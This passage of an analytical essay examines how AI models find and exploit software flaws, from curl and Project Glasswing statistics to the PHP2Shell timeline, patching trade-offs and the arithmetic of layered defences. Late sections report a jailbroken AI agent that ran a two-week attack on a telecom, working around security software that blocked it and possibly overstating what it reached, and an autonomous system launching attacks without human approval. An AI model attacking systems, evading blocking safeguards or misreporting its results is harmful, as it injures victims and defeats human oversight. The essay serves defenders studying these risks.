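| June 2026 | Trail of Bits, apparently with OpenAI's models | 22 issues, 1 confirmed vulnerability at the time |
| August 2026 | Mythos Preview and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing more |
| August 2026 | AISLE | 29 reports, 6 confirmed vulnerabilities within days |
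| November 2026 | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 5 confirmed |

In his newsletter *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025, Stenberg already thought he saw a "diminishing return". In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) he wrote that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find because earlier tools had already found the easy ones. He saw no sign that Mythos Preview was much better than those tools. The single confirmed flaw was of low severity, and none of the model's findings was a memory error.

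But the next version of curl, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, the most ever for one release, according to AISLE (2026). One had been in the code for 25 years (SC Media, *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug*). The September release fixed nine.

*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) covers the period between those releases. On 24 August Stenberg announced that Mythos Preview and Codex Security were finding nothing more. AISLE's tool then found six vulnerabilities, all of low severity, in a few days. Fort works for AISLE and uses the result as advertising, but Stenberg had published the other tools' empty results beforehand, and curl's developers decided which of AISLE's findings were real.

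The October release fixed 24 more vulnerabilities. One was a high-severity memory error, curl's first flaw with that rating since 2023. *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026 says it could lead to remote code execution, though only after a long run of bad luck. *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026 says Anthropic found the flaw less than two months after its model's scan had found nothing. Another 18 vulnerabilities were then waiting for the next release.

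A tool can stop finding flaws in a program that still has them. A different tool, a new prompt or a second attempt may find flaws in code that seemed safe after the first search. If Brian stopped testing because his own laboratory had found nothing for a month, he could miss flaws that remain.

curl does show signs of wear in the stock of *serious* flaws. By October, AI-assisted researchers had sent the project hundreds of reports and only one had led to a high-severity vulnerability. The OSS Scanner's five confirmed findings were all of low severity, and Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls them trivial enough to make him reconsider taking part. In the week before *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026, eight new reports arrived and the team confirmed none. One week is a small sample, though, and the team had also begun to reject more of the unlikely cases that it once accepted.

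Larger programs show less sign of running out of flaws. OpenAI's successor to GPT-5.5-Cyber built exploits for 948 Linux flaws, while GPT-5.5-Cyber had developed 24 exploits of the same kind. These flaws also appear to be common. Help Net Security reports that in an early run, 20 of the 200 exploits that the agents reported as successes had taken over the machine through a different zero-day from the one they were supposed to use.

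In another comparison, Carlini and colleagues kept the amount of searching constant by running each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points. These were in roughly a thousand open-source programs that a free public service fuzzes regularly. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. These are Anthropic's own results, and many of the crashes may not be useful to an attacker. Still, the results suggest that heavily tested programs contain many flaws that one model misses and the next one finds.

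### Too many reports to read

Anderson joked that Brian would report so many bugs that Microsoft would set its email to discard his messages. curl's developers came close to doing this when they refused vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 because the volume had worn them out. Stenberg explains the decision in a post on the same page as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

Maintainers can't ignore bug reports permanently. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds that arrived in recent months involved AI, and they are typically accurate but far too long. Models are still poor at judging whether a bug is a vulnerability. Of the OSS Scanner's 45 claims, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

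Someone has to read each report before the flaw can be fixed. If this takes two hours on average, 500 reports take 1,000 hours, which is all the time Paddy had in a year. Stenberg's slides give a range of hours to days per report. In a project run by volunteers, the number of unfixed flaws may therefore stop falling long before models stop finding them.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Anderson's second escape avoids the need to find flaws one at a time. In a *memory-safe language*, such as Rust, the compiler and automatic checks prevent a program from reading or writing memory that it shouldn't. If a programmer forgets to check the size of a photograph, the program may still stop, but the photograph can't overwrite neighbouring memory.

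Android provides the best-known evidence that memory-safe languages reduce memory errors. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that these errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. The company achieved this mostly by writing new code in memory-safe languages, without replacing all the old code. This had a large effect because flaws are most common in new code.

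How much a memory-safe language helps depends on the program. Stenberg counts 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 up to November, and thinks a memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17 per cent. The other 67 were kinds of error that Rust allows. In MIRI's terms, memory safety makes one explanation of why a program is safe much simpler, but a shop program written in Rust can still show a customer's address to a stranger.

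AI has made it cheaper to convert old programs. Stenberg describes a project that claims to have spent $8,600 on AI to rewrite curl in Rust in a little over three weeks, turning 185,000 lines into 340,000. During those weeks, curl's own developers made more than 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks. Mozilla has led the adoption of Rust but says it can't stop all other work to rewrite decades of older Firefox code.

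Even a program in a memory-safe language usually has parts where the protection is off. The cloud-software flaw that Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview couldn't turn into a working exploit was in such a part of a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that keeps several customers' systems apart on one computer. A monitor has to control the hardware, which works with raw memory addresses, so its programmers must switch off the language's checks in places. An error in one of those places let a customer's system write into the monitor's memory. A malicious customer could easily have used it to crash the host computer.

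The language still helped by confining this kind of error to marked sections, which people and models can search first. But those sections can include the code that separates one customer from another, where a flaw does the most harm.

Makers can also search for flaws similar to ones they already know. OpenAI's *patch the planet* describes a system that the security company Trail of Bits built with GPT-5.5-Cyber to extract patterns from past vulnerabilities and search other code for similar mistakes. Outsiders do the same. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes fixes, an "army of AI-using researchers" checks them for omissions and similar errors. One fix can thus lead to several more, so different searchers find the same flaws more often than Anderson's random testing would suggest.

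### Proving that a small program is correct

Anderson's third way out was to make the critical part small. In *formal verification*, specialists write a mathematical specification of what a program should do, then prove that the code does it for every possible input, with a computer checking each step of the proof. Testing can't do this, because even the one-kilobyte program in Yudkowsky's dialogue had 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

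The leading example is seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a proof that about 8,700 lines of its code follow their specification and contain none of the usual memory errors. If the proof's assumptions hold, an attacker gains nothing by searching that code harder, even with a much better model. This makes the code a *hard barrier*, a protection that an attacker can't pass without a further flaw, however long they work.

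The assumptions matter because they show where that further flaw might be. The 2009 proof assumed that:

- the compiler translated the source code correctly;
- the small parts written directly in the processor's own instructions were correct, as was the code that starts the machine;
- the hardware worked as its manual says.

Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The original proof also didn't cover secrets that leak through timing, as when one program infers another's data from how long an operation takes. A specification can itself be wrong. If Marlow's specification lets every employee read customers' addresses, a program correctly proved to meet it will still let them.

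seL4 achieves its small size by leaving most of an operating system's work to other programs. If Marlow ran its shop on seL4, the shop program could still have a flaw in its handling of photographs. The kernel could, however, stop an intruder who exploited that flaw from reaching anything the designers had walled off.

The first proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools and methods that others can reuse. At the same rate per line, a proof for the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 92,000 person-years. Models that write proofs may greatly reduce this labour, since a computer can check the proofs and nobody has to trust the models. People would still have to agree on what each part of Linux is supposed to do.

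### New flaws

Fixing flaws uses up the stock only if developers add new ones more slowly than they remove old ones, and even careful repairs can add some. Hackaday describes a flaw that let strangers log in to certain locked accounts on servers running OpenSSH, the standard program for remote login. It arose from three sensible changes, two made to a small system library in 2012 and one to OpenSSH in 2016. One kept attackers from overloading a machine, and another kept them from learning which accounts existed. Together the changes were dangerous only when the library and OpenSSH ran without a further login component. A researcher found the flaw by having AI agents compare many differently built versions of OpenSSH. Mozilla counts the flaws in one program, but this flaw depended on a combination of software, and there are many more combinations than programs.

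Models now write much of the new code, and early tests found many security flaws in it. Hammond Pearce and colleagues, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), gave the coding assistant GitHub Copilot 89 tasks, and about 40 per cent of the resulting programs were vulnerable. Veracode, a company that sells code-checking tools, tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found security flaws in 45 per cent of cases. Both tests used tasks in which security errors were likely, so these are not the rates for ordinary code, and neither covered the models of 2026. Models may also produce so much code that the total number of flaws rises even if each line is safer.

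A simple calculation shows how much better searching has to become. Suppose the maker of Marlow's shop program adds b new flaws each year and then finds and fixes a fraction f of all the flaws in it. The number left after each year's search settles at

b × (1 − f) / f

| New flaws each year | Share the maker finds | Flaws left after the search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 40 |
| 40 | 90% | about 4 |
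| 120 | 90% | about 13 |
| 360 | 90% | 40 |

If AI raises the share of flaws the maker finds from a half to nine-tenths, the maker can add nine times as many flaws each year without leaving more of them unfound in the long run. But the number left never settles at zero unless the search finds every flaw or the new code has none. The calculation also assumes that the last flaws are as easy to find as the first. Evidence from curl suggests they are harder, so the share found (f) may fall as the program improves. The maker would then do better to keep down the number of flaws added (b) by using safer languages and searching new code before release.

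## Whether fixes arrive before attacks

A fix for Marlow's shop software protects Marlow only once it is running on Marlow's server, and several people have to act before that happens. Until then, even if the software's maker has found nine-tenths of its flaws, Marlow is still exposed to all of them.

### From discovery to installation

Suppose the flaw in the handling of photographs is in a free image library that volunteers maintain and that the shop program's maker has built into its product. A security company finds the flaw with an AI model. The dates in the table are invented, but the two-week repair time is the average that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found.

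| Step | Who has to act | Day finished | What can cause delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The security company | 0 | Little, if a model does the searching |
| Checking | The security company, or the volunteers if they receive unchecked reports | 20 | Too few experts |
| Reporting | The security company | 21 | Volunteers who ask for fewer reports |
| Repair | The volunteers | 35 | Other work, or a fix that would break other programs |
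| Release | The volunteers, then the shop program's maker | 36, then 46 | Testing, or a maker that doesn't notice the library's fix |
| Installation | Marlow | 50 | An employee who installs updates only on Fridays |

The library's fix becomes public on day 36, and anyone who works out what it changed can attack Marlow's server until day 50. Marlow's employee is responsible for only four of those 14 days. The other ten pass while the shop program's maker puts the corrected library into its product and tests the result.

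By convention, people who find a flaw keep its details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner, so that users have time to install it. This only partly protects users of open-source software, because anyone can read the corrected code as soon as the maintainers publish it.

### Where Project Glasswing stalled

Anthropic's programme for defenders gives the fullest public record of these delays. On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, the company announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. It gave no total for how many the partners had fixed in their own products, but for its separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, it gave figures for each stage.

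| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The rows are not strictly successive stages, because the 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported unchecked to maintainers who wanted them that way. Still, the first long delay was on Anthropic's side. Nobody had yet checked 72 per cent of the suspected flaws, and Anthropic had not reported another 827 that were confirmed. The next delay was on the maintainers' side, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

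The larger sample also gives reason to be cautious about the model's own ratings. In April, contractors had agreed exactly with 89 per cent of its severity ratings. By May, reviewers had confirmed only 62 per cent of the flaws it rated high or critical as that serious.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the small number of fixes. Many reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and the people who do the repairs were already overloaded. The same announcement offers some support for the third reason. Companies that used Anthropic's Claude Security tool on their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, with a weaker model. These companies had paid staff and didn't have to report flaws to volunteers first.

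Six months later the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 37,966 open-source findings as of 2 November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed in its public ledger. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, thinks this looks like a "staggering failure".

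It is fairer to measure repair against the flaws that maintainers have heard about than against all candidates, because Anthropic (2026) counts as a candidate every distinct crash or suspected flaw that the model produces, before anyone has checked it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the ledger contained 4,866 flaws that Anthropic had reported and nobody had yet fixed. Adding the 217 fixed flaws gives a total of 5,083, of which maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent of the 37,966 candidates. In May, maintainers had fixed 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent, based on the totals that Coopersmith (2026) copied in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* on the day after the announcement.

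The ledger probably omits some fixes. VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. But even if all 442 vulnerabilities have been fixed, they make up less than 9 per cent of those Anthropic had reported.

The company explained in October that it had found more than 29,000 candidates but had people to review only about 6,000. Its OSS Scanner, the service that curl's developers tried, now lets maintainers request a search and check the results themselves, which moves some of the review work from Anthropic to the maintainers.

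Anthropic has also published a much larger number. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of some partners and doesn't show how many of the flaws they repaired. Schneier (2026) had already complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that there was "something fishy" about the data and that the company was asking people to take it on trust.

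### What attackers learn from a fix

An unfixed flaw is hard for an attacker to find, but once a fix is public, anyone can compare the new version of the program with the old one. If the shop program has 200,000 lines of code and the update changes 12 of them, an attacker knows that there was a flaw and roughly where it was.

A published fix removes most of the cost of searching for a flaw, because it shows an attacker which file to read. Anthropic spent nearly $20,000 searching OpenBSD, while its exploits for two known Linux flaws cost under $2,000 each. Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" and think n-days (known flaws) are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days (flaws not yet known to defenders). But an n-day works on fewer machines each day as people install the update.

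A fix can also draw attention to a nearby flaw that the maker has missed. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2025) describes a case at CrushFTP, which makes file-transfer software. The company believes attackers studied a code change it had made to fix one problem and worked out how to exploit another. In the same month, attackers broke into dozens of organisations through two SharePoint flaws that bypassed fixes Microsoft had released earlier in July. Both cases predate Mythos Preview by most of a year.

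To test how well the model could exploit known flaws, Anthropic gave it a list of 100 memory errors in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025, and asked it to pick out those that looked exploitable. The model chose 40 and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, using further flaws where necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, without human help after the first prompt.

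That means at least 21 exploits from a list of 100 flaws. An attacker who could use any flaw on the list had many exploits to choose from, but one who needed an exploit for a particular flaw would have been much less likely to get it. The exploits also required an account on the machine, so an attacker would have to take over Marlow's shop program before using one. The two that Anthropic describes in detail need a permission that is turned off on most carefully configured machines.

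The model may also have read about some of the flaws in training, since they had been public for over a year. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because they have seen the model write equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws, though outsiders can't yet check most of those.

### PHP2Shell

In October 2026 attackers began trying to exploit two flaws in PHP before there was a fix they could study. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let a stranger take over a server without a password. PHP runs on about 70 per cent of websites whose programming language is known. The dates below come mainly from Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

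| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Researchers at the security companies Calif and Wiz, working with an OpenAI project, find the flaws |
| 17 October | AWS records an attempted attack on a decoy server |
| 20 October | Someone leaks information about the flaws on an internet forum |
| 21 October, about 02:00 GMT | AWS starts to see further attempts, apparently from several attackers |
| 21 October, 14:00 GMT | PHP's developers publish the fixes |
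| Within two hours | Cloudflare, which protects websites, counts hundreds of thousands of attempts |
| 23 October | The scanning company Censys counts over 34.4 million PHP installations still open to attack |
| 26 October | Researchers report the first confirmed successes, and CISA lists the flaws as exploited |

AWS doesn't know how the first attacker learned of the flaws. The attacker may have found them independently or obtained the details from someone preparing the fix. Either way, Marlow would have had no fix to install on 17 October. After the leak, the Dutch cybersecurity centre, the University of Vienna and several French public bodies took their websites offline, which protected the sites but made them temporarily unusable.

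PHP's developers could have acted earlier. By their own account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, they had known of the underlying problem for two years without recognising how serious it was, and had argued over how to correct it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

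The millions of attempts produced few known break-ins. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes a confirmed success against a researcher's decoy server. The most serious case in Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* is a campaign that combined PHP2Shell with a Linux flaw to take control of 24 firewalls in four countries. Two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Unit 42, part of the company that makes the firewalls, says it checked the attackers' tools and results.

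The success rate is low partly because programs arrange their memory differently on different servers, so an exploit written for one server rarely works on the next. Hacktron, which sells AI security tools, reports that the best commercial models adapted the exploit to a new server within hours, while the freely downloadable models it tried failed. This supports Nyffenegger's view that attackers who rely on private models are at a disadvantage, at least for flaws this difficult. Hacktron expects the gap to narrow.

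### Attacks that nobody approved

In September 2026 Google's analysts had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). On 16 November they reported one such system, which they had found on a server that its operator had left open to the internet.

The system that worked from published fixes, which Google calls exploit_agent, used several language models to watch popular website software, write attacks and launch them without human approval. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that notes in the code were in Russian and that the victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

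NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google's account doesn't give the number of victims or establish that an attack the system wrote led to the theft of the data on the server. So there is good evidence that someone had automated the whole process and was running it, but weaker evidence of how often it worked. Google adds that such systems produce conspicuous traffic and sometimes invent details, including targets that don't exist.

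A case from August shows the speed more clearly, though people seem to have been more involved. Security researchers used AI to build working attacks within a day of the publication of two flaws in a program that offices use to manage printers. Hindustan Times reports that four days after publication, an attacker was hitting hundreds of organisations, probably using AI to help build the attack and choose targets. Inside one company, the attacker went from initial access to the most powerful account on the network in minutes.

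### How many flaws attackers use

Attackers appear to ignore nearly all published flaws. Google's figures show that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and Google saw attackers exploit 0.23 per cent of the year's flaws (Help Net Security, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, 2026). CNA (2026) reports a much higher count from VulnCheck.

| Source | Period in 2026 | Published flaws | Exploited flaws | Share |
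|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January to August | about 61,000 | 141 | 0.23% |
| VulnCheck | January to mid-November | 100,000 | 1,363 | 1.4% |

(The 61,000 is 141 × 431, which assumes that Google's 141 exploited flaws were all published this year.)

VulnCheck's total works out at about 130 exploited flaws a month and Google's at about 18, so the longer period explains little of the difference. The rest arises because Google reports exploitation that its own analysts have recorded, while VulnCheck also collects other organisations' reports. Observers can also disagree about when exploitation began. For PHP2Shell, the date is 17 October if attempts count, or 26 October if a confirmed success is required.

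The US agency CISA keeps its list to tell government agencies which flaws they must fix. It adds a flaw only if there is reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so it leaves out some flaws that VulnCheck counts. A flaw can meet this standard even if no attack has succeeded. On 27 October, CISA listed a flaw in a widely used compression program, although the only attempt that outsiders had documented failed when researchers replayed it in a laboratory.

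If Google's totals of 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026 include zero-days, subtracting the number of zero-days implied by its monthly averages also gives a rough count of n-days.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |

On these numbers, the use of n-days grew about two and a half times, while the use of zero-days grew by about 40 per cent. That agrees with Google's view that n-days account for most of the growth, perhaps because attackers use AI to study patches. Zero-days are still the larger group, but the table counts flaws rather than victims, and an attacker can use one n-day against hundreds of organisations that have been slow to update.

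Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity attributes to Anthropic, and he thinks this counts against Glasswing. At VulnCheck's overall rate, we would expect about six. But many of these flaws are recent, and the rate would also be low if defenders had repaired them before attackers found them.

### Hours against weeks

Attackers first tried to attack WordPress sites within hours of the fix for wp2shell, but organisations usually take far longer to install a fix. The Costa Rica News, citing Verizon's annual study of data breaches, reports that the median time organisations took to finish installing patches rose from 32 days to 43. The 45 days that finders traditionally allow after a patch would therefore give only about half of them enough time.

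Marlow is quick by this standard. If fixes come out on random days and the employee installs them every Friday, the average wait is three and a half days and the longest is a week. That would be soon enough for an attack like the one on the printer software, which came after four days, unless the fix came out on a Saturday or Sunday. It would usually be too slow for an attack within hours.

The most alarming figure for attackers' speed comes from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between a flaw's publication and its first exploitation. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* reports the site's average as under 20 hours, but cautions that the data "might not be as relevant" as they seem.

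An average like this can include only flaws that attackers have exploited, and it changes as time passes. Suppose 1,000 flaws become public on 1 January. Attackers first use one of them after a day, one after two days, one after nine days and one after 300 days. At the end of January the average time to exploitation is

(1 + 2 + 9) / 3 = 4 days

By the end of the year it is

(1 + 2 + 9 + 300) / 4 = 78 days

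The flaws haven't changed, and attackers have never attacked 996 of them. The average time from publication to attack looks short for any recent month because slow attacks haven't happened yet. Including zero-days lowers the average further, since attackers use those before publication, when faster patching couldn't have helped. The Costa Rica News also reports that the average fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025, but doesn't explain how it counts zero-days.

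The first attack anywhere may also come long before the first attack on Marlow. To set a patching schedule, a defender would need to know what share of unpatched machines attackers reach within one day, one week and one month. Cheap automated attacks would raise all three shares, even if the first attack came no sooner.

### The cost of haste

Installing every fix immediately also has risks. In November 2026 a series of failures interrupted people's work, travel and access to their bank accounts. CNA reports that the causes were still unclear, but security experts and US officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was at times "creating short-term disruption". Yuval Itzchakov, whose company sells automated attack testing, said that emergency patches go into essential systems within hours, often without full testing,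 and change components that everything else depends on.

The number of fixes makes careful testing harder. According to the security company Qualys, Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025.

Marlow can compare the two risks with invented numbers. Suppose one update in a hundred breaks the shop, costing $2,000 in lost sales and repairs, and that Marlow would hear about the bad ones from other customers if it waited a week. Installing an update immediately then has an expected cost of $20. If Marlow waits while attackers are exploiting the flaw, they have a 1 per cent chance of reaching its server that week and causing a $200,000 loss.

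| What Marlow knows about the flaw | Chance that attackers exploit it | Expected cost of waiting a week |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, using Google's rate | 0.23% | about $5 |
| Nothing, using VulnCheck's rate | 1.4% | about $27 |
| Attackers are already using it | 100% | $2,000 |

For an average flaw, the choice depends on whose count Marlow believes. If attackers are already using a flaw, Marlow should clearly install the fix at once. Google recommends fixing these flaws first, and India's cybersecurity agency has asked organisations to fix them on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible.

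This rule only works once someone has noticed the attacks. CISA listed PHP2Shell five days after the fix came out, and by then Cloudflare had already recorded millions of attempts to exploit it. Defenders therefore also have to judge which flaws attackers are likely to want, such as one that lets strangers take over most of the world's websites.

### What automatic updates leave

With automatic updates, Marlow's server doesn't have to wait until Friday for a fix. If the shop program's maker releases one on Saturday morning, the server can have it by that afternoon. The maker can also update a small group of customers first and stop if the update breaks their shops, but the customers updated last then stay exposed for longer.

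But the server can install only fixes that someone has released. Automatic updates would not have helped against the attempt on 17 October, and in the invented example they would have saved Marlow four of its 14 days. In early November PHP's developers still had no fix for a related flaw they had announced on 23 October. The flaw affects only unusual configurations, and the developers recommended turning off the feature involved.

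Many owners don't know that they are running the software. The attackers who took over the 24 firewalls used the firewalls' management web pages, which run on PHP. The owner of such a firewall can't install PHP's update and has to wait for the firewall's maker to produce its own.

Old products are harder to protect. When the PHP flaws became public, 73 per cent of PHP installations online ran versions that the developers no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* reports that the developers published fixes for a few of these versions, but only for people able to build PHP themselves, and published none for version 7.3 or earlier. Website owners can move to a newer version, but may have to rewrite parts of their site that don't work with it.

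Some older devices no longer receive patches. After cyberattacks on French supermarkets in October, Danfoss, which makes refrigeration controllers, said that most of the systems that failed were models of this kind. Their owners can replace the controllers or restrict who can reach them over the network.

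## Whether layered defences hold against a tireless attacker

Restricting access to an old refrigeration controller doesn't fix its flaws, but it keeps most attackers from reaching them. Marlow needs similar protections because some attacks will arrive before the fix does. Under RAND's scale, defending against the most capable states takes as many as eight independent layers. Layers have traditionally worked partly by wearing out human attackers, but an AI attacker can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing.

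### Seven layers on one server

Suppose a stranger uploads a photograph that exploits a flaw in Marlow's shop program. Seven kinds of protection could limit the damage.

1. *Less exposed software.* Marlow can switch off functions it doesn't use and make the administrator's login page reachable only from the office. Attackers can't use a flaw in software they can't reach, but the shop still has to accept photographs.
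2. *Mitigations.* The operating system can load programs at unpredictable places in memory and stop a program that shows signs of damage. The photograph may then only crash the shop program. These protections do little against errors of logic.
3. *A sandbox.* Confining the part of the program that handles photographs forces the intruder to find a second flaw.
4. *Narrow permissions.* The shop program has to look up single orders but never needs the whole customer list. If the database refuses to hand over the list, the intruder has to collect addresses one by one, which is slow and easy to notice.
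5. *Separated networks.* Firewall rules can stop the web server from opening connections to the office computers, so that losing one doesn't mean losing the others.
6. *Detection.* Marlow can record logins and database requests, and have a person or a program look through them for anything odd.
7. *Recovery.* Backups that the server can't alter allow Marlow to rebuild after an intruder deletes or encrypts its data. They can't undo the theft of the customer list.

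### One attempt in ten thousand

Suppose an intruder has to pass the mitigations, the sandbox, the permissions and the network separation, and that each lets through one attempt in ten. If they fail independently, the chance of passing all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. Someone who needed a day for each attempt would have to work for 27 years on average.

Software can make attempts much faster. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents the same way Cairn does, took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2. At that price and speed, 10,000 attempts would cost €20,000, and 20 copies running in parallel would finish them in 12 days.

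If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.0001, this comes to about 63 per cent for 10,000 attempts and 95 per cent for 30,000.

These figures assume that failure costs the attacker nothing. Suppose instead that each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the attack, because someone notices it and closes the way in. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

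p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If d is 1 per cent, the result is also about 1 per cent, however many attempts the attacker can make, because on average the defender would stop the attack after about 100 attempts and the attacker needs 10,000.

Blocking the internet address an attack comes from doesn't end it, since the attacker can rent another. An attacker who doesn't care which shop they rob can also make one attempt on each of 10,000 shops. They still have a 63 per cent chance of getting into at least one, even if every shop shuts them out after the first failure. Good alarms therefore help a company that someone has singled out, but do much less to reduce the total number of break-ins.

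### Where the arithmetic fails

One discovery can defeat several layers at once, as with Coral's seven hidden keys. Suppose one administrator's password controls Marlow's sandbox, database and firewall, and the attacker obtains it in one attempt in 100. The chance of success per attempt then rises from 0.01 per cent to about 1 per cent. Even if each failure still has a 1 per cent chance of ending the attack, the attacker eventually gets in about half the time, and adding four more layers under the same password would hardly change that.

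Attackers can also practise unobserved. Anyone can install the shop program and its operating system on their own computer, as Kues did with WordPress, and refine an exploit until it works every time. The table shows how the 1 per cent figure changes if this practice makes some of the four layers certain to fail.

| Layers the attacker can rehearse | Chance of success per live attempt | Chance of eventual success |
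|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 1% |
| One | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two | 1% | 50% |
| Three | 10% | 92% |

Marlow runs the same operating system as thousands of other companies, so an attacker can probably practise getting past the mitigations and the sandbox on another copy. But the attacker has to discover Marlow's own passwords, permissions and firewall rules on the live system, where a mistake may set off an alarm.

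The formula also treats every attempt as a fresh start. In practice an intruder who gets out of the sandbox stays out and works on the next layer. Passing four layers one after another takes about 40 attempts on average instead of 10,000. With the same 1 per cent penalty for each failure, the chance of passing them all is

(0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01))⁴ ≈ 0.71

or 71 per cent. To bring that back down to 1 per cent, each failure would need a 24 per cent chance of ending the attack.

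An AI agent attacked a European telecommunications company in this cumulative way for more than two weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. The research firm Malbear Labs found the attacker's working files, including more than 70 session transcripts, in a folder that anyone could open. When security software blocked an attempt to exploit a known Linux flaw, the agent changed its approach without instructions from its operator. When the software blocked a tool for carrying data out of the network, the agent wrote a replacement. The software worked both times, but the attack continued. Malbear doesn't say in its report whether it checked with the victims, so the agent may have exaggerated what it reached, which it claimed included millions of patient records.

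### Friction and hard barriers

An attacker's chance of getting through a layer also depends on what makes it difficult. *Friction* makes an attack slow or tedious, whereas a hard barrier, such as seL4's verified code, stops any attacker who has no other flaw to exploit. Carlini and colleagues expect hard barriers to remain important, but they expect protections that rely mainly on friction to become considerably weaker, because models get through tedious work quickly. They report that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks.

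| Target | What stood in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, attacked over a network | Several protections together | No working exploit after several thousand scans |
| Linux kernel, attacked from an ordinary account | Unpredictable memory addresses and other protections | Nearly a dozen working chains of two to four flaws |
| FreeBSD kernel, attacked over a network | A number to guess; the usual protections didn't apply | Complete control |

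Mythos Preview found many Linux flaws that a stranger could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defences kept it from exploiting any of them. The failure of one model in April 2026 doesn't prove that no exploit exists. Still, the model had working exploits for other targets, so lack of skill alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

The same model succeeded repeatedly when it started from an ordinary account on the machine. A single flaw in the kernel often allows only one forbidden action, such as writing to memory. Linux places its kernel at a random position in memory each time the machine starts, so an attacker who can write to memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. The model used one flaw to learn the position and another to write to memory. In one case it didn't need a memory error to learn an address, because the kernel exposed one by design.

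Carlini and colleagues count this randomisation as a hard barrier, which fits the definition because the attacker did need a further flaw. But the strength of such a barrier depends on how hard that flaw is to get, and OpenAI's 948 exploits suggest that such flaws are plentiful inside Linux.

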